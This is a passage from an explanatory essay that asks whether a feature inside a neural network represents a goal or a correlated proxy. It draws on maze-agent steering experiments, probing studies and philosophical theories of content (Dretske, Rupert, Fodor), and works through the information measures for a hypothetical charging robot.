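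To test whether the channels affected behaviour, the researchers *resampled* them. They ran the network on one maze, copied the values of the 11 channels, and inserted those values while the network processed another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the locations differed and in 11% when they matched.

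The 11% is evidence that the channels may also carry something else, and so is a second measurement. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, swaps from mazes with the cheese in the same place changed the action probabilities by 0.88%, and swaps from mazes with cheese at random locations changed them by 1.26%. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. Cheese location made a clear difference only for the cheese channels, but swapping those channels was more disruptive than swapping the others even when the cheese hadn't moved. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts, and suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on action.

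The most striking experiment changed one number out of 32,768. The researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position for some chosen part of the maze, and the mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and calculated a *normalized path probability* for each square. For a direct path of t steps, this is

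$$P = \sqrt[t]{\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

where π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the network takes the correct next step. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures are closer to a probability per step than to a probability of arriving. With a value of 0.647 at every step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a single deviation only about 1% of the time, although it could still get there after a detour.

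Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to steer towards. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other cheese-related mechanisms the researchers hadn't found.

### Why steering by a cheese channel doesn't make cheese the goal

Suppose someone moves the pin for a bakery on a driver's map, and the driver goes to the new spot. This shows that she uses the pin, but not that she wants bread, because she may be going to the bank next door. The edit to channel 55 has the same limitation. It may give the network a false location for the cheese, which another part of the network uses to pursue either cheese or something that had always been found with cheese.

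The edit also bypasses everything that normally activates the channel. A value of +5.5 has the same effect whether the channel represents cheese, a yellow patch or "cheese or yellow patch", so the mouse's response is no evidence for one of these over the others. Similarly, if the engineers raise F and the robot drives into an empty corridor, that fits equally well with F representing stations, lamps or "station or lamp".

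Another maze experiment suggests that the network's response to cheese involves a good deal of detection. Mini and colleagues recorded all 128 channels with and without cheese in a maze, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. But in many mazes the mouse then behaved as if the researchers had hidden the cheese, so the subtraction may have removed the network's ability to see the cheese there rather than its motivation to get it. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, which fits "cheese at this spot" better than a general desire for cheese. Adding the vector had no effect on cheese-seeking. It should have had some effect if the vector encoded the strength of a desire, though the network may already have been responding as strongly as it could.

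Movement toward the corner doesn't seem to depend on a visible object. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a maze network from the same study by Langosco and colleagues. With no cheese in the maze, the network still moved up, toward the corner, with a probability above 80%.

Millikan's nectar mark may be the best model for the cheese channels. They record a location, and the network often sends the mouse there. But the mouse ignores many marked locations, especially those far from the corner, so something else in the network helps determine whether the mouse goes to a marked location. Mini and colleagues call the channels a goal representation, which is reasonable if that means a representation of where a possible goal is.

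### Does editing the feature redirect behaviour?

Editing F is still the right first check, since a feature that doesn't influence behaviour can't be a goal feature. The engineers can raise F in an empty corridor and see whether the robot drives in, then set F to zero with a station in view and see whether it drives past. They should also edit randomly chosen features by the same amount, because a large enough disturbance to almost any feature might change the robot's route.

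*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how much this control matters. The researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that read some property from a network's activations, on an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. They then used the trained probes to edit the activations and push the agent into particular plans. In tests that changed the agent's own route, these edits succeeded 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer. Edits based on untrained, random probes succeeded 28% to 34% of the time. Without this comparison, a 30% success rate could have been mistaken for weak evidence of a goal feature.

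A failed edit is also hard to interpret, because if editing F alone has no effect, the robot may still have a station goal that other features carry. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigates grids given to it as text. Probes located the goal square to within two squares on average, but editing a single layer at the text positions used for the probes didn't change the model's choice of action. Edits changed the action only when made across all layers at once, and only at the text describing the grid or immediately before the action.

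If the edit does work, the engineers still need to check whether the feature is a goal or a detector that serves one. They can do this by keeping the scene the same and changing the robot's task. Suppose the robot sometimes drives to a station and sometimes carries a parcel past it without stopping. A pure detector should fire equally on both kinds of trip, whereas a goal feature should fire mainly when the robot is going to the station. The engineers can't make this comparison with a robot that has only ever had one task, because teaching it a second would change the network under study.

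### Does the behaviour persist around obstacles?

A feature can control behaviour without representing any outcome. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) calls a state a *trigger* if it reliably produces one behaviour. For example, when a nerve cell in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts, but the firing doesn't represent the command to contract. Ward argues that a directive state represents an outcome only if it can help bring that outcome about through different behaviours. For example, a state in a monkey's premotor cortex may represent grasping if it leads to different finger movements for different objects. Attributing content to the state then explains how the monkey manages to grasp things in varying conditions.

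Ward also requires the state to make a specific contribution, meaning roughly that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. Parts of the cerebellum keep a person balanced while throwing a ball, but that doesn't make them represent throwing.

To test the robot, the engineers can raise F for a spot at the end of an empty corridor and put a crate in the way. If the robot pushes against the crate, F may be a trigger for driving forward. If it backs up and takes a side passage to the same spot, F does what Ward requires. They should then raise F for a different spot and see whether the robot goes there instead. Channel 55 does fairly well on these tests. The same kind of edit led the mouse along differently shaped paths, and moving the edit changed the destination, but the edit often failed for squares far from the mouse's usual route.

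A network may fail at an obstacle simply because it lacks skill. In the grids that Arghal and colleagues used, the language model always chose the best move when there were no inner walls, but only 66.6% of the time in the most maze-like grids. They used a probe to decode where the model represented the walls, the goal and itself, then checked whether its errors made sense on that decoded grid. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, but the comparison helps separate errors caused by a poor map from errors caused by a different goal.

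The researchers also tested the model on a grid where it had to collect a key to open a door in its path, and it reached the goal every time. Then they removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest it may have learned from text about games that keys bring progress. So an agent can be good at getting past obstacles to the goal it was given and still be drawn to something else.

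The obstacle check therefore shows whether F helps get the robot to a place in more than one way, but not whether the robot goes there because of the station or the lamp.

### Does the mixed response belong to the network or to the tool?

The engineers need to know how they found F before they draw conclusions about the robot from F's response to both stations and lamps. If F is a single neuron, its values come straight from the network. If F is a direction in the activations, they found it with a tool that may have combined things the network represents separately.

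Suppose they trained a probe to recognize stations, using frames from the robot's own training. Every station in those frames had a lamp above it, so the probe could succeed by reading the network's lamp signal, its station signal or a blend of the two. The probe faces the same ambiguity as the robot did. A *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a small number of active parts, has a similar weakness. It can use one part for "station with lamp" instead of two separate parts, and nothing in the training frames penalizes this.

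In the study by Arghal and colleagues, a probe correctly labelled the goal square in 83% to 99% of cases but also labelled several nearby squares as the goal. They took this as a sign that the model has a blurred map. However, they had balanced the probe's training data by repeating examples of rare kinds of square, such as the goal. That makes a classifier more likely to use the rare labels, so some of the blur may come from the probe. On 11×11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer labelled 75.7% of squares correctly, while a simpler linear probe labelled only 39.1% correctly. The activations contained the information in both cases, but a more powerful probe may also work out things that the network never uses.

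Probe results can also mislead depending on when in training the model is probed. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that linear probes could identify the current subgoal in a six-layer sequence model trained on recordings of goal-directed behaviour without subgoal labels. Probe accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% halfway through the network. The probes did worse on versions of the model trained for more than 100,000 steps. The model may have lost some of the information by then, or may have stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

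Even when looking at raw channels, the observer has to make some choices. Trim and Grayston looked at early and middle layers of their maze network and found no channel that singled out the cheese, whereas Mini and colleagues had found 11 in theirs. The networks may have differed, or one team may have looked at a layer or a maze where the cheese was harder to see.

The engineers can check F by retraining the probe on frames that show stations and lamps separately. This might give separate directions for stations and lamps, and editing each might affect the steering differently. In that case, "station or lamp" described the probe's output, and the engineers should repeat the earlier checks on the two new directions. If several tools find the same mixed feature, and the robot's steering responds to it in the same way whichever object activates it, the mixture probably belongs to the network.

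Researchers should also follow the signal into later layers, because a network can correct an imperfect station detector's errors there, for example by combining its output with a feature that detects bare floor. If F fires at a lone lamp but the robot drives past, F may misrepresent the corridor without the robot as a whole making a mistake.

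## Measuring which candidate the feature carries information about

Suppose F passes these checks, so that it steers the robot and its mixed response comes from the network rather than from the engineers' tools. The engineers still have only four firing rates to work with: 98% for a station with a lamp, 60% for a lone station, 90% for a lone lamp and 2% for neither. Informational theories offer a way to derive a content from such rates. They hold that a state represents what it carries information about, or what it carries the most information about, and they differ over how to measure that information.

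### Dretske's requirement of certainty

Written out, Dretske's 1981 requirement for a signal r to carry the information that a condition C holds is

$$P(C \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(C \mid k) < 1$$

where k is what the receiver already knows. The second part excludes anything the receiver could have been sure of without the signal.

Requiring a probability of 1 rules out false information, so if content is simply information, error is impossible. Even if every earlier firing of F came with a station, one firing at a lone lamp pushes the probability below 1. F then has no station content, so that firing can't be an error about stations. Dretske therefore applied the condition only during a learning period. Artiga and Sebastián add the practical objection that one natural state hardly ever makes another certain.

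F has this practical problem even in training. Suppose 500 training frames show a station with a lamp and 500 show neither. F fires on 490 of the first kind and 10 of the second, so a station is present in 98% of its firings. Dretske's standard requires 100%, so F carries no information about stations. The engineers might count F as firing only at very high values, until no false alarms remain, but then "station", "lamp", "station or lamp" and "station under a lamp" would all have probability 1 when F fires.

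Dretske's further rule for such ties, as Roche and Sober explain in *Disjunction and Distality*, is roughly that the content is the most specific condition the signal guarantees. Under this rule, the content is the conjunction, "station under a lamp", because it implies the other three conditions. But by the same rule, a child who had only ever seen birds in daylight would have a concept of *bird in daylight*.

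Another option is to require a high probability instead of certainty. Roche and Sober object that any cut-off is arbitrary, since there is no reason to choose 0.95 over 0.949. A more serious problem is that the disjunction is always at least as probable as the lamp, whatever F does, because every frame that shows a lamp also satisfies "station or lamp". Ranking candidates by their probability given the signal can therefore never place the lamp above the disjunction.

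This qualifies Fodor's argument that a state set off by dogs and foxes correlates better with "dog or fox" than with either. Roche and Sober point out that he used "correlation" to mean the probability of the cause given the state. The statistical correlation coefficient can be higher for a single disjunct than for the disjunction. In one of their examples, X always causes the state, while the much more common Y causes it only 15% of the time. When the state occurs, the probability of X rises from about 18% to 39%, but the probability of "X or Y" falls from 82% to 61%, so the state is positively correlated with X and negatively correlated with "X or Y".

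### Usher and Rupert turn the probability around

We can ask how probable it is that F fires when there is a station, rather than how probable a station is when F fires. The psychologist Marius Usher built a theory of content on this idea in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). In his theory, comparisons between conditional probabilities fix what a concept represents, so it need not represent everything that causes it. His *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (2004) gives the example of a vulnerable animal that raises many false alarms. Most of its "danger" states occur when there is no danger, but the state can still represent danger if danger triggers it more reliably than anything else does.

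Usher describes the measure as mutual information, but for a single state R and a single candidate C it is

$$\log \frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R)}$$

which is not what information theorists usually mean by that term. P(R) is the same for every candidate, so this formula ranks them exactly as the plain firing rate P(R | C) does. Roche and Sober make the same point and distinguish this quantity from the usual one, which is an average.

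Usher's theory also compares states with one another. R represents C only if C is more probable given R than given any other state in the system. If the robot had a second feature that was a better sign of lamps, F couldn't represent lamps. Artiga and Sebastián object that this rules out two states with the same content, though brains often represent one thing twice, for example through sight and hearing. Networks may do so too, but on this theory at most one of the 11 cheese channels in the maze network could represent the cheese.

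Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, offers a simpler rule for a narrower class of cases, inner symbols for natural kinds such as horses or water. Each symbol refers to the kind with the highest *success rate*, which is how often members of the kind cause that symbol when they cause any symbol at all. A horse that goes unnoticed doesn't count against the rate. The rate for horses can be high even if actual horses cause only 5% of a person's "horse" thoughts, with conversation and memory causing the rest, because horses that cause any thought nearly always cause a "horse" thought. Cows do so only occasionally, such as when someone mistakes one for a horse on a dark night.

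The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the rule with a table of encounters. One kind triggers a symbol in four of six encounters, a second in three of three, and a third in one of four. Under the rule, the symbol refers to the second kind, although the first has triggered it more times.

Almost every image activates some feature in a network, so F's success rate for an object is close to its ordinary firing rate. However, Rupert counts an object as a cause only if the symbol would not have occurred without it. Removing the station from a frame that shows both objects leaves a lone lamp, for which F fires 90% of the time, and removing the lamp leaves a lone station, for which F fires 60% of the time. On most of these frames, then, neither object would count as a cause of F's firing. The figures below ignore this requirement and credit each object with every firing in its presence.

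### Mutual information in the robot

Mutual information in the usual sense also takes account of what F does when the candidate is absent. It measures how much finding out whether the candidate is present reduces our uncertainty about whether F fires, on average. (The reduction is the same in the other direction, from F to the candidate.) For a candidate C,

$$I(C;F) = \sum_{c,f} P(c,f)\,\log_2 \frac{P(f \mid c)}{P(f)}$$

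where c runs over "present" and "absent", and f over "fires" and "doesn't fire". The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, argues that parts of neuroscience already rely on a theory of this form without stating it, on which a state represents whatever it shares the most mutual information with.

It is easiest to calculate as a difference between two uncertainties. If F fires with probability p, the uncertainty is

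$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

and the mutual information is H for all frames together, minus the average of H for frames with the candidate and H for frames without it, weighted by how many there are of each.

F fires on half of the 1,000 training frames, so the starting uncertainty is H(0.5) = 1 bit. Once we know whether a frame shows a station with a lamp, F fires with probability 0.98 or 0.02, and the uncertainty is 0.14 bits either way. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 bits. This figure is the same for "station", "lamp", the disjunction and the conjunction because they are present on exactly the same frames, so no other statistic from these frames could separate them either.

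In a test set of 1,000 frames, 250 of each kind, F fires on 245 frames with both objects, 150 with only a station, 225 with only a lamp and 5 with neither. It fires on 625 frames in total, so the entropy of its firing is H(0.625) = 0.954 bits.

For the lamp, 500 frames have one and F fires on 470 of them (94%). On the other 500, it fires on 155 (31%). So

$$I = 0.954 - \left[0.5 \times H(0.94) + 0.5 \times H(0.31)\right] = 0.954 - 0.610 = 0.344$$

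For the disjunction, 750 frames have a station, a lamp or both, and F fires on 620 of them (82.7%). On the remaining 250 it fires on 5 (2%). So

$$I = 0.954 - \left[0.75 \times H(0.827) + 0.25 \times H(0.02)\right] = 0.954 - 0.534 = 0.420$$

The same steps give 0.169 bits for the conjunction and 0.086 for the station. The table compares this measure with three others on the same frames. "Rise" is how much more probable the candidate is when F fires than across all frames.

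| Candidate | Probability when F fires | Rise | F's firing rate when present | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station or lamp | 99.2% | 24.2 points | 83% | 0.42 bits |
| Lamp | 75.2% | 25.2 points | 94% | 0.34 bits |
| Station under a lamp | 39.2% | 14.2 points | 98% | 0.17 bits |
| Station | 63.2% | 13.2 points | 79% | 0.09 bits |

The disjunction ranks first in two columns, and the lamp and the conjunction each rank first in one. The conjunction has the highest firing rate because that measure doesn't count false alarms. F fires on 380 frames that don't show a station under a lamp, but these don't lower its 98% rate for the conjunction. Including frames with only a lamp or only a station would lower the rate, because F fires less often for either object alone than for both together. Mutual information counts both false alarms and misses, so it better summarises how closely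 F's firing matches each candidate. But the candidate with the highest mutual information isn't necessarily what F represents.

A good detector need not score well on every measure. Rupert discusses an argument by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that the best kind of reliability depends on the consequences of mistakes. An animal that seldom finds food and loses little by a mistaken attack should attack at the slightest sign of prey. If a mistaken target might eat the animal, it should attack only when nearly certain. Similarly, if a wasted trip does the robot little harm but a missed station leaves it with a flat battery, a useful station feature would fire on slight evidence, even though it would often be wrong.

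Rupert answers that his theory requires only a higher success rate than any rival kind has, not a high one. But this still limits how poorly a feature can detect what it represents. Artiga and Sebastián describe predators that avoid bees and are fooled by droneflies, harmless insects that look like bees. Suppose bees and droneflies each set off the predator's "bee" state 60% of the time, and droneflies are more common. The state seems to represent bees, since otherwise we couldn't explain why the predator leaves the insect alone. Yet the two rates are equal, and if droneflies set off the state at a slightly higher rate than bees, the theory would imply that the state represents droneflies.

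This is a serious limitation for learned goals, because a proxy can easily be a stronger trigger than the target, especially if the proxy is brighter or easier to see. Usher's and Rupert's rules allow for error only where the wrong object is a weaker trigger than the right one. F fires for 90% of lone lamps and 60% of lone stations, so the rules exclude the possibility that F is a poor station feature that lamps often trigger by mistake.

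### How the mix of frames changes the answer

The engineers chose to show 250 frames of each kind. Suppose they had found only 10 lone stations, and F fired on 6 of them. The disjunction's mutual information would then be 0.665 bits and the lamp's 0.647, so the disjunction's lead would shrink from 0.08 bits to 0.02. F's response to each kind of frame would be the same, but the two candidates differ only on lone stations, and there would be few of those.

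A different change reverses the order. With only 50 frames that show neither object and 250 of each other kind, the feature carries 0.19 bits about the lamp and 0.13 about the disjunction. The disjunction is now present on 750 of 800 frames, so learning that it is present gives us very little information.

Firing rates also depend on the mix of frames whenever a category covers more than one kind. With only 10 lone stations, F's rate for stations rises from 79% to 97% (251 out of 260), because nearly all of those stations have a lamp above them. The rate for lamps stays at 94%, so comparing the two objects by firing rate would now favour the station.

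This isn't a flaw in the arithmetic, because information in the mathematical sense is defined in terms of a probability distribution over events, as Isaac (2018) notes, so someone has to choose the distribution. Usher suggests a neutral context, in which circumstances that favour one option balance those that favour another. Four equal groups don't achieve this balance, because a lamp appears in half the frames, while "station or lamp" is true of three-quarters. The only way to make all four candidates equally common is to leave out frames with only a station or only a lamp, and the remaining frames can't distinguish the candidates.

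The engineers could instead use the mix that the robot will encounter at work, which is the right choice for predicting how often it will go wrong. But if that mix also determined what F represents, the building's owner could change what F represents by taking down some lamps, with no change to the network. Artiga and Sebastián raise this objection to informational theories in general, comparing it to changing what a frog's state represents by killing some bees.

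Counting only the robot's actual history doesn't help. Stations and lamps tie in training. Once testing begins, every test frame becomes part of the history, so the engineers' choice of frames would help determine what F represents, when the tests were supposed to reveal it. Rupert leaves open whether encounters that might have happened should also count. If they should, the theory again needs a way to decide how many of each kind to include.

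The engineers should report the four firing rates alongside any summary, since changing the number of frames of each kind doesn't systematically change those rates.

### Why nearer causes come out ahead

Suppose that lamps affect F only by putting a green patch in the image, and that a lamp sometimes fails to produce one because something blocks the view. F's firing rate for lamps is then an average of its rate with a patch and its lower rate without one, so it must be lower than the rate with a patch. By this measure, F represents green patches rather than lamps, and the same reasoning would favour a station's image over the station.

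Roche and Sober prove a general version of this result and combine it with the disjunction problem. They consider eight simple rules that pick a content from probabilities alone, along with 240 combinations of them. A rule passes their disjunction test if it picks X over both Y and "X or Y" on at least one possible set of probabilities. It passes their distality test if, on at least one such set, it picks an object over both the object's own cause and the nearer effects through which the object reaches the state. Both tests are weak, and some rules pass one of them, but none passes both. Two alternatives, the correlation coefficient and a rule based on averaged mutual information, both fail the distality test.

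Roche and Sober found one rule that passes both tests. It squares the candidate's probability given the state and subtracts the square of the candidate's ordinary probability. They don't recommend it, because there is no obvious reason to square the numbers and because it fails a stricter disjunction test in which both X and Y make the state more likely. Stations and lamps both make F more likely, and on the balanced test frames this rule picks the disjunction. Roche and Sober still think theories based on probabilities deserve more work, and they say only that the versions they tried fail.

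### Deciding which candidates may compete

Another candidate is "an image of the kind that makes F fire". Because the network is deterministic, F fires on all such images and no others, so this candidate has a firing rate of 100% and is certain whenever F fires. Its rise is 37.5 points, and it shares 0.95 bits with F, which is all the uncertainty about whether F fires. It scores higher than every other candidate in every column of the table, but it is also the crude causal theory's answer, on which F can never be wrong.

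So none of these measures can select a content until something else has limited the list of candidates. Rupert limits it to natural kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "fox on a dark night at a distance" doesn't seem to be one, so it can't compete with "dog". But charging stations and green lamps aren't natural kinds either. Artiga and Sebastián report that Rupert counts any kind that is useful to a successful science, provided the science doesn't deal in meanings. Light of a particular wavelength is useful to optics, but charging stations aren't. On this reading, the rule might admit the green light and exclude both objects that the engineers care about.

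Applying Rupert's principle here is also somewhat circular, because he states it for symbols that are already natural-kind terms, and whether F is one depends on what F represents. He allows a symbol to refer to two kinds if their success rates are roughly equal and well above any other kind's. If we apply the principle to lamps and stations anyway, their rates of 94% and 79% are probably too far apart, so F would represent lamps. With only 10 lone stations, the rates would be 94% and 97%, and F would represent both.

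Heemskerk limits the list to contents that could help explain some capacity of the system. This is sensible for face recognition, where we know the capacity concerns faces and the candidates can be measurable things such as the distance between the eyes. For the robot, the capacity itself is in dispute, because we can describe it as reaching stations or as reaching lamps. The description we choose determines which object gets onto the list.

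Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, weigh evidence about content using the Akaike Information Criterion, which rewards a statistical model for fitting the data and favors simplicity by penalizing each adjustable number. They leave aside what makes a state have that content. In the most direct application to F, each candidate is a model with two adjustable numbers: F's firing rates when the candidate is present and when it is absent. The penalty is the same for all the candidates, so the criterion ranks them exactly as mutual information does. A model with four rates, one for each kind of frame, scores better than all of them despite its larger penalty. It accounts for 0.52 bits but doesn't determine on which frames F is correct.

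A better rule is to fix the list of candidates before measuring F, and to include only things that the engineers can add to or remove from a scene without consulting the network. This rule excludes "an image of the kind that makes F fire" for a reason unrelated to what F represents. The station and the lamp remain, and the most solid result is that the lamp beats the station in all four columns on the balanced frames.

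The rule doesn't settle whether a combination such as "station or lamp" can count as a candidate. Banning the word "or" wouldn't settle it either, because a single term can usually cover the same content. Roche and Sober point out that the puzzle about a frog that snaps at both flies and pellets arises just as much for "dark object" as for "fly or pellet". The robot's engineers could call anything that is a station or a lamp "charging equipment", and the feature would still carry 0.42 bits of information about it.

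## Testing whether one causal link depends on the other

The engineers have measured how often stations and lamps each make F fire, but not whether one does so only because the other does. Suppose every station has a small green status light, and a lone station makes F fire only because the network responds to that light as it would to a lamp. F's response to stations would then be a by-product of its response to lamps, which is a reason to call the response to stations a mistake. Fodor built the *asymmetric dependence* theory of content on this idea in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and revised it in *A Theory of Content* (1990).

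### Fodor's conditions

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory, a state represents dogs if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that dogs cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because dogs do, whereas dogs would go on causing it even if the other thing stopped.
3. The dependence is *synchronic*, which means that it holds at a single time. Breaking the link from dogs would break the other links at that same moment.

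These laws can have exceptions. Hilary Putnam, who criticizes the theory in *A Theory of Reference*, compares them to a geologist's rule that, other things being equal, rocks of one stratum lie below rocks of another. So there can be a law that stations cause F, even though 40% of lone stations don't cause F.

The 1990 version, which Mariano's *Double Disjunctivitis* lists in full, adds two requirements. Dogs must have caused the state on some occasions, and something other than a dog must have caused it on others. Fodor needed the second requirement, *robustness*, because ordinary causal chains can also show asymmetric dependence, as he explains in a passage that Rønning's *Naturalizing Meaning* (2008) quotes. Suppose a switch lights a bulb by turning on a current. The link from switch to bulb depends on the link from current to bulb and not the reverse, but the glowing bulb doesn't represent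 the current. It fails the robustness requirement because only a current can light it. F meets the requirement whichever object it represents, because stations, lamps and a few empty frames have all made it fire.

The state D from the earlier example shows how the theory is meant to work. Foxes in poor light set off D because they look like dogs. If looking like a dog no longer set off D, neither animal would. But if the creature learned to tell foxes from dogs, only dogs would still set off D. The fox link therefore depends on the dog link and not the reverse, so D represents dogs, and applying it to a fox is a mistake. The theory also rules out "dog or fox" as what D represents, because a law that both animals cause D would fail once the creature learned to recognize foxes, while the law that dogs cause D would survive. In Fodor's words, "false tokens are metaphysically dependent on true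 ones", where a token is one occurrence of the state.

The theory also excludes causes further back in the chain than the object. Fire makes smoke, and smoke makes people think of smoke, but Fodor argued that the thought isn't about fire. If fires stopped producing smoke, smoke from elsewhere would still cause the thought. Similarly, the building's power supply lights the lamps and so activates F, but F doesn't represent the power supply, because a battery-powered lamp would also activate it.

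Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, discusses a version in terms of possible worlds. There must be a world in which only dogs cause D, and it must be closer to the actual world than any world in which other things cause D and dogs don't. Boghossian argues that this commits Fodor to something Fodor had criticized in his rivals, a situation in which only the thing represented can cause the state. The engineers can use this requirement by trying to alter the network so that F responds to only one of the two objects and to nothing else.

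### Why the order of learning doesn't count

Suppose the training logs show that F responded to lamps from the first week and to stations only from the third. Under the synchronic condition, we can't infer from this order that the lamp link is basic.

Fodor added the condition because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, so the bell link depended on the food link when it formed. But salivation isn't a thought about food, and it can't be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds the strange case of someone who learns to apply a "dog" state to dogs only by observing foxes. The dog link would have formed because of the fox link, but the state still shouldn't mean *fox*. The test for the robot is therefore whether stations would stop making F fire if lamps stopped making it fire now.

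In *Covariance II*, Cummins calls the synchronic condition rather ad hoc. In his example, a tribe needs mice for a potion, but mice are so rare that the children practise catching shrews. Shrews set off a state in a girl called Broomhilda, who wouldn't recognize a mouse if she saw one. She acquired the state for the sake of catching mice and could acquire it only from shrews, so historically each link depends on the other. Cummins still thinks her state represents mice. If he is right, its content comes from the purpose of the training, and experiments on Broomhilda's present responses won't reveal it.

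### Ways to break a link in a network

Engineers testing a trained network have to choose a method for breaking a causal link. Fodor and his critics argued mainly about thoughts and words, and could imagine a broken link without saying how to break it.

The easiest test is to change how an object looks, for example by fitting the lamps with blue bulbs. This needs no access to the inside of the network and leaves it intact. But it breaks the lamp link before any light reaches the camera, so it can't change how a station affects F. The engineers would find that each link survives the loss of the other, whatever the network is like inside. Cummins makes the same point about mice: if they became extinct, shrews would still cause the "mouse" state.

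Silencing a *route*, a group of channels through which an object affects F, is more informative. The engineers can find the lamp route by adding a lamp to a frame and seeing which channels change. To silence it, they hold those channels at the values they have on frames with neither a lamp nor a station, then show the network a station alone. Silencing takes effect at once and is easy to undo, so it meets the synchronic condition, but the engineers may miss part of a route. As with their earlier edits to F, they should also silence the same number of unrelated channels for comparison.

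Editing the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, changes how it responds to every frame, which is closer to breaking a law. The difficulty is choosing the edit. If a search program looks for any change that stops lamps from making F fire, the change it finds may well stop stations from doing so too. If the program must also preserve F's other responses, it will keep the response to stations whenever it can, and the links will look independent.

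The size of an edit is a poor guide to which world is closest, although using the smallest edit that works might seem fairer and would give "closest world" a definite meaning. In many networks, one can double the weights leading into a unit and halve those leading out without changing any output, but doing so changes which edits count as small.

The engineers could also retrain the robot, penalizing trips to lone lamps until F no longer fires for them, and then test it on lone stations. This resembles learning to tell foxes from dogs, and it shows whether the network can learn the difference. But the station link may change during retraining for unrelated reasons. Retraining also produces a different network, in which the channel that used to be F may have a different function.

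Retraining can create new links as well as break old ones. The philosopher Ned Block objected to Fodor that the letters "cow" could have meant *tree*, and that trees, not cows, would then cause people to produce them. According to Mariano, Fodor replied that breaking the cow link breaks the others only if all else stays equal, and that Block had added a link from trees as well as removing the one from cows. So if F fires for red doors after retraining, that isn't evidence of what it represented before. Mariano thinks Fodor's reply assumes too much, because independent links already exist. For example, a person might produce the letters "cow" on remembering a tree with that word carved in its bark.

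Silencing is the best of these methods for a first test, because it is quick and reversible and adds no new links.

### Four possible results for the robot

The engineers first check that silencing works. F should almost stop firing for lone lamps when the lamp route is silenced, and for lone stations when the station route is silenced. Suppose both rates fall below 5%. The engineers then need to know how silencing each route affects F's response to the *other* object. Wherever possible, they silence channels that are on only one of the two routes.

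| Lone stations with the lamp route silenced (60% before) | Lone lamps with the station route silenced (90% before) | Dependence | Content of F on Fodor's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | Station link depends on lamp link | Lamp |
| 58% | 6% | Lamp link depends on station link | Station |
| 5% | 6% | Each depends on the other | No verdict |
| 58% | 89% | Neither depends on the other | No verdict |

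We would expect the result in the top row if stations made F fire through their status lights. These lights are faint, so suppose the network responds to them only when it also detects a station's outline. Silencing the outline channels would then stop only stations from making F fire, while silencing the channels for green light would stop both stations and lamps. In that case, F represents the proxy, and the robot is wrong whenever F fires for a lone station, even though its trainers want it to go there.

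If the rates are 58% and 6%, lamps make F fire only through channels that stations also use. Perhaps a lamp post looks like a thin version of the station's pillar, and the green glow makes up for the thinness. In that case, F represents the target, and the robot that stops under a lone lamp has mistaken the post for a station.

Each link could depend on the other if F needed both green light and an upright shape. A station has a green status light and a pillar, and a lamp has a green bulb and a post. In that case, neither the station nor the lamp is basic, and the engineers should add "green light on an upright" to their list of candidates.

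When neither link depends on the other, two separate detectors may feed F. According to Cummins, the links in a genuinely disjunctive concept are independent in this way. Fodor's theory may therefore give "station or lamp" as the content of F here, but only if "station or lamp" can itself figure in a law and nothing else independently makes F fire.

Real results may fall between these patterns. Silencing the lamp route might only halve F's firing for lone stations, from 60% to 30%. Fodor's conditions don't provide for partial dependence, so the engineers would do better to report the size of the drop than to assign F a single content. His conditions also apply to every other cause of F's firing. If green exit signs account for the 2% of empty frames on which F fires, the engineers can conclude that F's content is lamps only if silencing the lamp route also stops F from firing for exit signs.

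### Where the two routes meet

Both routes lead to F, so they must meet somewhere. If the engineers silence a channel after that point, F stops firing for both stations and lamps, just as it would if they unplugged the camera. This would happen whether F represented stations, lamps or either, so it doesn't support any one of these interpretations over the others. It doesn't even show that each link depends on the other, since some earlier channels may carry signals from only one of the two objects.

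A shared stage can also create a false asymmetry. In a diagram in *Covariance II*, mice and shrews both cause a "mousey look", and the look causes the "mouse" state. A break between the look and the state stops both animals from causing the state, whereas a break between one animal and the look stops only that animal. Cummins points out that Fodor gets the asymmetry he wants by breaking the mouse link after the look and the shrew link before it. Breaking either link after the look breaks both, and breaking either before it leaves the other intact, so there is no asymmetry when both links are broken at the same stage.

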